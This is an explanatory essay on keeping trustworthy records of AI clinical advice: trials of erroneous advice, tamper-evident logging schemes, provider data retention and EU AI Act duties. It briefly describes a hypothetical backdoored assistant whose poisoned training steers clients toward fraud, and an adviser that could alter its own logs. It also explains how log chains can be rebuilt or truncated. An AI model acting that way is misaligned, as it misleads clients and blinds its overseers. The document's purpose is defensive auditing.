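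The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

This is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than correct advice, even among people trained to check it. It does not show how often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap comes from help the other group did not get. A third group with no advice, or a record of each physician's diagnosis before the advice, would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

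Consulting the model was also voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The average therefore includes physicians who never saw the errors. Similarly, if a hospital doesn't log whether a clinician opened the advice, an investigator reviewing a single case can't tell a wrong decision made without the adviser from one made because of it.

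### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-documented example from real care is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It runs in the background of the electronic medical record and uses a language model to check notes as the clinician writes them. A green result means no concerns, a yellow result is a notice the clinician may open, and a red result is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it unchanged.

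*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

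There are reasons to be cautious about those figures. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda's managers could see in the logs what the model received, what it returned and what the clinician's final notes contained. The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. Penda mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last result in at least one category was still red. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts were resolving hardly more of them than clinicians who could not see them.

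Korom and colleagues point out that a visit left in red could mean that the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or chose not to act on it. Penda had to watch clinicians at work to learn more. The system had slowed down, so feedback arrived late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the consultation, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians, the rate of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

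One death during the first month shows how a missing field can limit an incident review. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgments and red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen. The record of the AI's output was enough to show that the advice might have helped, but not whether the fault lay with the display or with the response to it.

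*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that looked more closely at how clinicians responded. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics and found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

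Most of these responses fit neither column of the four-cell table. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would have hidden where most of the unjustified decisions occurred. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures such as reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. For a review of one incident, the practical approach is to compare the text of the advice with the text of the order and use the category only as a search label.

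### Clicks, reasons and surveillance

An acknowledgment proves that a pop-up appeared and that somebody dismissed it, but not that they read it. Time in view is also limited evidence. Half a second on a long answer rules out careful reading, but a minute doesn't prove it, because the clinician may have been talking to the patient. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* included a stricter test, in which participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. Clinicians on a ward would soon resent such a test, so the hospital could instead have them type the dose themselves, which at least shows that they noticed the number.

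If the prescribing system will not continue until clinicians give a reason, the reasons are likely to become boilerplate, because a busy clinician can choose the first item on the list every time. Asking for reasons only when clinicians reject advice makes accepting it quicker, which may encourage the bias towards acceptance that the hospital wants to detect. It would be better to ask for a reason in the same few high-risk situations, whether the clinician accepts or rejects the advice, and to drop the question if nearly everyone gives the same answer.

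The user's own first judgment is the most informative field to record and also the most burdensome to collect. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and compared those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's with those who saw the model's first. Clinicians who answered first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could be due to chance, but those who answered first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded six participants in that group who had not followed the instructions.

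Spending 92 seconds on each of the hospital's 2,000 daily consultations would take about 51 hours of staff time a day. Covering only 40 high-risk decisions would take about an hour, and a single dose takes less time to enter than a diagnosis. This is a strong argument for asking only when the decision is dangerous and hard to reverse, such as starting an anticoagulant.

The hospital should also keep the clinician's first judgment out of the model's context window. Everett and colleagues gave the model the clinician's assessment, and in a sample of cases the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. An adviser that has seen the clinician's answer may simply repeat it, so any agreement in the record would mean very little.

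Staff are most likely to object that this logging is surveillance. Penda sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. It meant this as encouragement, and the rates improved, but another employer could use the same figures for discipline. Judging staff by these figures can also reward the wrong behaviour. By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest rates had reached zero, so they left no red alert standing, whether it was correct or mistaken. A clinician might reach zero by giving better care, obeying every alert, or rewording the notes until the light changed. Staff who expect blame may also avoid the official adviser and ask a chatbot on their own phones, which leaves the hospital with no record.

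The hospital can reduce these risks by collecting less and restricting who sees it. Recording scrolling and viewing times is worthwhile for high-risk advice but hard to justify for a request to reword a letter. Managers can use figures for whole wards, while individual records stay closed unless an incident review needs them. Aviation has faced the same problem with cockpit recorders and protected testimony, though patients' privacy requires further limits. The hospital has to write its rules down before the first incident, because staff have little reason to trust a promise made afterwards. The record can also help staff, since without the display log, the clinician who ordered 20 mg could not show that the guideline's version number had been out of view on the page.

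## Protecting records against alteration and loss

The display log can clear the clinician only if other people believe it. The hospital wrote the log, keeps it on its own machines and may become the defendant. A record's trustworthiness depends on four properties, and a technique that secures one often does not help with the others.

| Property | Meaning for the record of 12 March | What serves it |
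|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed "version 3" since the software wrote it. | Hash chains, Merkle trees, write-once storage |
| Completeness | The search, the laboratory query and every other step have an entry. | Sequence numbers and comparison with other systems' logs; a hash chain helps only against later removal |
| Authenticity | The entry came from the hospital's adviser, at the time stated. | Signatures and, for the time, trusted timestamps |
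| Accuracy | The patient's creatinine clearance really was 42 ml/min. | None |

No technique for protecting records ensures that they are accurate, because each one preserves whatever the software wrote down. If a nurse put the wrong patient's name on a blood sample, a complete, unaltered and signed log will still contain the wrong patient's result. British sub-postmasters similarly objected that the Post Office's accounting records showed shortfalls that did not exist.

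### A hash chain, step by step

Any change to a file changes its hash. A hash chain extends this to a whole log by making each entry's hash depend on the one before it:

H(i) = SHA-256(H(i−1) || entry(i))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that always outputs 32 bytes, and "||" joins two pieces of data end to end. H(0) is a fixed starting value, such as all zeros.

Suppose the hospital's log has four entries for the anticoagulant question. The software joins the zeros to entry 1 and hashes the result to get H(1). It then joins H(1) to entry 2 and hashes that to get H(2), and so on. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

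| i | Entry | H(i) as stored | H(i) recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinician 2281 asks for a starting dose | 5b20… | 5b20… |
| 2 | Search returns AC-DOSE version 3 | c41d… | 19ae… |
| 3 | Laboratory returns 42 ml/min | 77f0… | e203… |
| 4 | Model answers "Start on 20 mg once daily." | 0a9c… | b85f… |

Now suppose someone changes entry 2 to read "version 4", to hide that the superseded guideline was still in the document store, but doesn't change the stored hashes. When an investigator recomputes the chain from the beginning, H(1) matches the stored value but H(2) doesn't, so entry 2 is the first that was altered. H(3) and H(4) don't match either, although nobody changed those entries, because each hash depends on the one before it.

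### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

A slightly more careful forger would replace the stored hashes too. The formula is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can copy the right-hand column over the stored one, and the chain will then pass every check. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library, reports about 22 microseconds per chained entry. At that rate, if the hospital's 2,000 daily consultations produce ten entries each, one processor core could rebuild a year of them in under three minutes.

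Deleting entries from the end of the log is easier still. If somebody deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed them at nine positions but missed them at the last event, which has no later event to check it against. They also tested forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log that begin the same way and shows them to different people. The chain alone caught none of these, because each version was internally consistent.

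To make a rebuilt chain detectable, the hospital should give the latest hash to someone it does not control. If that party holds H(4) = 0a9c…, a rebuilt chain that ends in b85f… will not match. The hospital should also give them the number of entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) relies on known entry counts to detect a shortened log.

Entries written since the last hash was lodged can still be altered. A hospital that lodges a hash once a day could change the record of the morning's advice that afternoon, after staff have learned of the bleed. It would be better to lodge a hash every hour, and another as soon as anyone reports an incident.

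### Schneier and Kelsey's untrusted machine

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a machine that keeps a log, is only sometimes in contact with a trusted machine, and that an attacker might take over. The aim is to protect the entries written before the takeover.

Their scheme adds a secret to the hash chain. The logging machine and the trusted machine share a starting key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the key can produce. It then replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the logging machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but can't feasibly reverse the hash to recover earlier keys and so can't forge earlier entries. The attacker can delete entries, but the trusted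 machine will detect this at the next contact.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker who takes over the logging machine can make it write anything from then on, and that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them. They also wrote that the problem disappears if a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine is always available, because the logging machine can send each entry there as it creates it. Most hospitals have such a connection, so this simpler arrangement is better for them.

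Later systems built on the idea, and some weakened it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on KennyLoggings, a system that stored its codes unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and put back the code that had been correct before those entries were added.

The scheme also assumes that the danger is an intruder. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 mailing-list message in which Kelsey cautioned that such logs work only if the logging machine records events accurately when it writes them. If the hospital owns both machines and is itself under suspicion, a patient's family gains very little from the scheme.

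### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made the stricter assumption that nobody should trust the logger at all. Their logger publishes a signed hash of the whole log after every new event. Outside auditors can demand proof that a particular event is in the log and that the current log extends an earlier one without changing it.

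A plain hash chain makes these proofs bulky. To check entry 2 against a lodged H(1,000,000), an investigator needs all the entries in between, nearly all of which concern other patients.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. With the four entries above, the software first hashes each entry separately to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. Hashing E and F together gives the root, the value the hospital stores externally.

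To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the hospital hands over the entry and two hashes, A and F. The investigator hashes the entry to get B, hashes A with B to get E, hashes E with F, and compares the result with the lodged root. If they match, the investigator knows the entry is the one the hospital committed to, without having seen the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the hospital made one entry per consultation, the log would reach a million entries after about 16 months. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, and they estimate that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB for the same log.

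This matters as much for confidentiality as for speed. The hospital can give the family's expert the 12 March record and a proof small enough to email, without disclosing anyone else's consultation.

Crosby and Wallach also insist that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. A hospital gains nothing by publishing roots that nobody keeps or compares. An outside auditor should hold the roots, check that each extends the one before, and ask for proofs of randomly chosen records. The hospital must not be able to predict which records will be chosen.

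### Signatures, timestamps, write-once storage and clocks

In court, a message authentication code has the drawback that anyone who can check it holds the secret key and so could also have forged it. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check, so the family's expert can verify a record without being able to forge one. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that signature-based logging needs more computing resources for both the logger and the verifier. Signing each hour's root instead of each entry can reduce this load.

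A signature shows which key signed the record, but not who used the key. If the private key is in a file on the adviser's server, every administrator of that server can sign. The verifier must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log. The software in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) never accepts a key stored beside the signature as proof of its own validity, because a forger could supply a matching key and signature.

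A trusted timestamp is one practical way to lodge a hash. The hospital sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. The authority never sees the log. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format. *Auditable logs?*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, compares such a service to a notary and recommends using it at scheduled intervals and after anything important.

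The timestamp proves that the log existed by a certain time, but the hospital could have made up the entry a minute before. To also establish the earliest time at which later entries could have been logged, the hospital can add each timestamp it receives to the log as an entry. The hashes of all later entries then depend on that timestamp, so nobody can have computed them before the authority issued it.

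Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer to record hashes on a public blockchain, which they estimate would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network. Parties who distrust each other would then not have to agree in advance on whom to trust. They concede that a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on one, and they did not test the two methods against each other. An established timestamp authority is probably enough for a hospital.

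Of the techniques here, only write-once storage prevents alteration rather than just revealing it. Schneier and Kelsey mention recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper, and note that the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Modern versions are usually appliances run by software. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such an appliance "depends on correct operation", so the hospital should still lodge hashes of its contents. Write-once storage also cannot add an entry that the software never sent.

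None of these techniques fixes a wrong clock. If the laboratory's clock runs four minutes fast, a correction logged at 14:05 happened at 14:01, before the adviser fetched the kidney result rather than after. Besides synchronising its clocks, the hospital should regularly log the measured difference between them, so that an investigator can adjust for any drift. Within a single log, sequence numbers show the order of events more reliably than times do.

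### What the protection costs

*AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, provides the most detailed measurement for language models, but it concerns changes to a model, not advice. The team fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to predict film ratings, training only a small set of added parameters on one workstation with an RTX 4060 graphics card. After each training step, their software hashed the change in those parameters and added a record to a hash chain.

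A run of 1,000 steps took 63.0 seconds with the log and 59.6 seconds without it, averaged over five runs. The log therefore added 3.4 milliseconds per step, or 5.7%. Each record was about 611 bytes, and checking 1,000 records took 0.04 seconds. Li and colleagues also deleted records, reordered them and corrupted their hashes, in 20 trials of each kind, and the check caught every case. They did not test the case where a provider invents an entire consistent history afterwards, which they acknowledge their design can't detect by itself.

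Hashing accounted for 97% of the added time, and most of the data hashed was the change in the model's parameters. An advice record of about 60 kB contains much less data to hash, so 3.4 milliseconds is not a reliable forecast for the hospital. Four other benchmarks are closer to the hospital's situation, including *CascadeLedger* (2026), which measured the recording of requests that pass through several models. In every case, the developers tested their own software.

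| Source | Item logged | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one training step | 3.4 ms |
| *AuditWeave* | one event | 0.02 ms |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | one agent action, mostly simulated | 0.05 ms |
| *CascadeLedger* | one request, about four events | 0.24 ms |
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | one policy decision | 0.14 ms |
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | one policy decision | 16 ms |

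Beshane's two figures matter most because the hospital has to choose between fast logging and protecting records from a server crash. Software usually hands a record to the operating system, which writes it to the disk a little later. If the server crashes in between, the clinician has the advice but the hospital has no record of it. Waiting for the disk to confirm the write closes this gap, but in Beshane's test it took over a hundred times as long and limited the system to about 240 records per second.

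Both numbers are acceptable for the hospital. The anticoagulant answer took four seconds, so another 16 milliseconds would add 0.4%, and 2,000 consultations a day is far below 240 per second. The adviser should therefore display an answer only after its record is safely on the disk.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

The recorder must be beyond the control of the system it records. Tan called for this in 2001 because intruders erase their tracks. An AI adviser that can run commands or write files through tool calls may also be able to change its own log, by accident or otherwise. A hash chain computed after the log was falsified would protect the false version.

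In the hospital, the recorder should run on a separate machine under separate accounts. The adviser may send it entries but may not read, change or delete any. The staff who administer the adviser should not administer the recorder. The recorder should take its data from the traffic itself, so that it stores the laboratory's actual reply and not the model's description of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder likewise logs the command that ran and the result that came back, and leaves out the model's reasoning.

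This arrangement still misses anything that bypasses the recorder. If a developer connects the adviser directly to the laboratory system, the recorder does not capture queries sent that way, and its log still looks sound. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their design does not guarantee completeness.

Comparing the recorder's log with records that the adviser does not write can reveal such gaps. The laboratory server keeps its own list of queries, the document store's database may log its searches, and network equipment can count connections to the model's provider. If the laboratory server lists 1,940 queries from the adviser on 12 March and the recorder has 1,912, 28 are missing from the recorder's log, and the server's list shows which ones. *Mandato* (2026) proposes making this comparison a formal test. Testers would deliberately restart parts of the system and calculate what share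 of the calls that reached the tools also appear in the log. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect.

Comparing records from different sources is also the nearest thing to a check on their accuracy. If the recorder has 42 ml/min and the laboratory's database has 24, at least one is wrong. But two records can match and both be wrong if they come from the same mislabelled sample, so an investigator has to find out where each source got its data.

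Two independent logs can also protect each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest hashes and each log the one it receives. If the recorder and the laboratory server did this every hour, anyone who rewrote an old entry in one log would have to rewrite the other log too to avoid detection.

### Dropped entries and silent outages

Most missing entries probably have ordinary causes, such as an overloaded logger, rather than forgery. Zhao and colleagues put several loggers under heavy load and found that the existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of events, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. When they added cryptographic protection to one existing logger, its losses rose about 35-fold. These programs record operating-system activity, which produces far more events than a hospital's AI adviser does, so the percentages don't apply to advisers. But an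 adviser's logger can also drop an event before it enters the hash chain, and the chain will still verify without error.

Sequence numbers expose such losses if the adviser assigns them before it sends the entries. A recorder that receives entries 4,011 and 4,013 can then detect that 4,012 is missing. Beshane's software will not open a log with a gap in its numbering, even if every remaining record is intact.

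A complete outage is harder to notice because no entries arrive. If the disk fills up or a password expires, logging can stop while the adviser keeps answering. The recorder should therefore receive a short "still running" entry every minute and alert somebody when one is missing.

Even that would miss a partial failure. For example, a software update might switch content capture back off, so that new entries are still logged but without any text. To catch this, staff can ask the adviser a test question every morning, retrieve the record and confirm that every field is there.

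The hospital must also decide in advance what the adviser does when logging fails. Beshane's software stops altogether after a failed write. This protects the evidence but leaves clinicians without the adviser, perhaps on a busy night. A reasonable compromise is to block questions about doses, which clinicians can look up in the guideline themselves, and let the adviser keep rewording letters.

### Erasing personal data from an unalterable log

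A hospital may have to delete a patient's personal data because the patient has a right to erasure or because the retention period has run out. If the data is in the hash chain itself, deleting it breaks the chain.

The hospital can solve this by keeping the details out of the log. The log entry contains only a random record number, the time and a hash, while the hospital encrypts the text and keeps it in a separate store. To erase the text, the hospital destroys the encryption key. The encrypted text may survive on backups, but nobody can read it, and the chain still verifies because the log entry hasn't changed.

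Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each event's key from a master key for a whole batch of events. Deleting one event's key therefore achieves nothing, because anybody with the master key can calculate it again. They have to destroy or re-encrypt the master key instead. A hospital would do better to generate a separate random key for each advice record and make sure it can also delete that key from its backups.

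The hash that remains after a key is destroyed can also reveal data. Beshane warns that a hash does not keep guessable data secret. If the log holds a hash of only the patient's creatinine clearance, anyone can hash every whole number from 1 to 150 and see which one matches. Schneier and Kelsey's chain avoids this because it hashes the encrypted text, which nobody can guess without the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the readable text, so someone could still guess a short, predictable entry after its key is destroyed. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In their view, that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

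Crosby and Wallach offer an alternative for expired entries, in which the log server can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

Encryption also creates a new way to lose evidence. If the hospital loses a key, the record becomes as unreadable as if someone had deliberately erased it, and the hash proves only that the record once existed. The hospital needs to keep copies of the keys and the encrypted text in at least two places, under different administrators. It should also require two people to approve each erasure, and log who requested it, who approved it and why. Without that entry, an investigator who finds the record of 12 March unreadable cannot tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

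## Who holds the records, how long they are kept, and what the law requires

The hospital can protect, copy or erase only the records it holds. The AI provider holds others, a cloud company may hold more, and each organisation deletes data on its own schedule. An investigator's findings depend heavily on which of them will cooperate.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its training data and the records of how it was developed. Normally only the provider has all this. An investigator with grey-box access has the deployed system's logs, system prompts, document store and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. The hospital has grey-box access, as do most organisations that use another company's model.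 An investigator with black-box access has only inputs, outputs and timing, and must ask somebody else for anything more. A regulator who arrives after an incident usually starts with black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often patchier. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of a financial firm, poisoned training examples make an AI assistant steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to those examples with high confidence. The firm shows with medium confidence that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the harmful pattern exists but cannot tell whether it came from the model or its inputs, and by then the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented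 the case and assigned the confidence levels themselves, so it does not measure how much access helps investigators.

The patient's family in the anticoagulant case has less access than that regulator. They never saw the question or the answer, so they don't have even black-box access until the hospital gives them something.

### What disappears first

Computer investigators traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first, so they copy a machine's memory before its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers of evidence. The table starts with the shortest-lived layer and adds who would usually hold each one in the hospital's case.

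| Layer | Usual holder | Whether it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the chips that run the model | Provider | The next request may overwrite it; recovery is mostly an aspiration |
| 2. Context window | Hospital, then provider | Usually lost with the request unless somebody logs it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Both | Only if somebody was already capturing it |
| 4. Ordinary server memory | Both | Recoverable in principle, but current tools read it poorly |
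| 5. Request and response logs | Both | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6. Document store and search index | Hospital | Recoverable, but changes as staff edit it |
| 7. Saved traces of tool calls, and an agent's memory | Hospital | Depends on the software |
| 8. Model weights | Provider | Stable |
| 9. Training data and development history | Original developer | Most stable |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain what caused an incident is often the hardest to get for those first affected. Their position paper does not measure how fast each layer of evidence decays or how often each one settles a case.

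That conclusion fits poisoned training data well but the anticoagulant case less well, because the version number of one retrieved passage explained the error, and the hospital could have recorded that number. The weights and training data last for years, but another organization holds them, so the hospital has to rely on its contract to get help with anything that depends on the model's internals.

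### What providers keep

A hospital's provider may not have a copy of every request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm justifies it. Its Responses API, one of the interfaces through which a customer's software calls a model, also stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Conversations saved through another interface stay until the customer deletes them.

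Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told business customers in June 2026 that by default it deletes inputs and outputs sent through its API within 30 days (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). By September, its *API and data retention* stated that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A 30-day limit is only a maximum, and a provider could delete everything after an hour and still comply, so a hospital can't plan an investigation on the assumption that records will last 30 days.

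According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for at least 30 days, including for the versions released in November 2026. The purpose is security. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that retention is essential to catch attacks spread over many requests, even though customers would dislike it.

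Providers also keep some data for much longer. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. A clinician's question about a fatal overdose could conceivably trigger a flag, and the provider might still have a copy after the hospital had erased its own.

Many organisations that handle sensitive data ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to approved customers, and Mistral's *Zero data retention* describes similar terms for API calls that do not need stored data. Even under these arrangements, Anthropic may keep flagged content, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also make a model ineligible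 for zero retention for a given customer after written notice. Anthropic's software does not block features that fall outside a zero-retention arrangement, so a hospital developer who starts using its file storage creates a copy at Anthropic, perhaps without telling anyone.

When an AI provider retains no data, the hospital has the only copy of the records available to an investigator. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and customers investigate using the information in their own systems. Anthropic plans a similar system and, until then, lets some eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention. Under both approaches, the customer is responsible for the evidence.

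The hospital also needs to know which company to ask for records. If it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any retained data stays in that cloud company's environment. OpenAI notes that data sent to outside tool servers falls under the policies of the companies that run them. A single recommendation might therefore leave records with four organisations that delete them on different dates.

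### Hidden reasoning and retired models

Many current models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Providers generally do not show customers the original text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers can get the number of reasoning tokens, and a summary only if their software requests one. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back in later turns, and a setting determines whether a summary is included.

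The hospital should turn on summaries for high-risk advice and also save the encrypted copy, which it cannot read but the provider might be able to decrypt for an inquiry. The contract should settle whether the provider would agree to do this and whether it would still have the key.

Providers also retire the models themselves. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may retire a preview model after two weeks. It scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026. A patient who complains eight months after an incident could find that the model is no longer available, even if the hospital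 has a perfect record of its inputs.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, and OpenAI can sometimes provide dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. But neither measure gives customers an automatic right to rerun an old request.

Settings and stored prompts can disappear in the same way. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, so a hospital using that version could not resend the temperature of 0.2 in its record. OpenAI's reusable prompt objects let customers store prompts with OpenAI and refer to them by an identifier, but OpenAI scheduled the feature for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A deployer that had logged only the identifier would have lost the text unless it moved the prompt into its own code before then.

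### What a deployer should secure in advance

Some gaps are in an organisation's own logs. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes asking for logs and hearing three days later that the organisation couldn't find them or had never stored them. She says that firewall logs of connections to AI services are likely to be lost first. Her company sells incident response, and she gives no figures, but a hospital can check for the same problem by extending its test retrievals to every system and supplier.

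The contract with the provider should cover at least these points:

- **A preservation duty on notice.** When the hospital reports an incident and lists the relevant response identifiers, the provider stops deleting the matching records and confirms this within a day. It keeps them until the hospital releases them. If the hospital notices the bleed after a week, 23 days remain of a 30-day period, so a clause that gives the provider a month to reply is useless.
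- **A minimum retention period**, or a written statement that the provider keeps nothing. A maximum is not enough.
- **Notice of changes** to the model, its default settings or the provider's own filters, and confirmation on request of which model version answered.
- **Access to retired models** for investigators, for an agreed time and at an agreed price.
- **Rules on hidden reasoning**, including who may ask the provider to decrypt it.
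- **The same duties for subcontractors**, including the cloud company and any outside tool the adviser calls.
- **Disclosure to others.** The provider should agree in advance to answer questions from a regulator, a court or the patient's expert, under confidentiality if necessary.
- **Survival.** These duties should continue after the contract ends, because a hospital may well change provider after an incident.

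A single hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of this from a large provider. It could buy jointly with other hospitals, or use a model whose weights it can download. Downloading the weights would let it keep the model for as long as it likes, although it would probably still know little about the training data.

### Logging and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. These are either systems for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, or AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, which include many medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In June, AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, still gave the original date of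 2 August 2026. A dosing adviser would probably count as medical-device software, so the 2028 date would apply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. The Article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", though Dehghantanha and Homayoun read it as requiring enough to reconstruct how the system functioned. The Act lists no minimum fields for systems that give advice. Article 12 lists them only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where they include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced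 a match and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years under Article 18. If these duties had applied on 12 March 2026, the six months for the anticoagulant log would have ended on 12 September. Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years and starts at the end of the year in which the injured person learns of the claim, so a German patient who learned of it in 2026 could sue until the end of 2029. A hospital that aims to keep logs for six months could easily have none left by then. The appropriate period for a dosing adviser may well be longer, but the Act leaves providers and deployers to work out how much longer.

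The hospital should also check whether the Act treats it as the provider of the AI system. It does if the hospital builds the adviser on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name. The hospital then has to design the logging, maintain the documentation and report incidents, and cannot assume that the model's maker will do so.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a critical-infrastructure incident. The provider can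 file an incomplete report and add to it later. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead.

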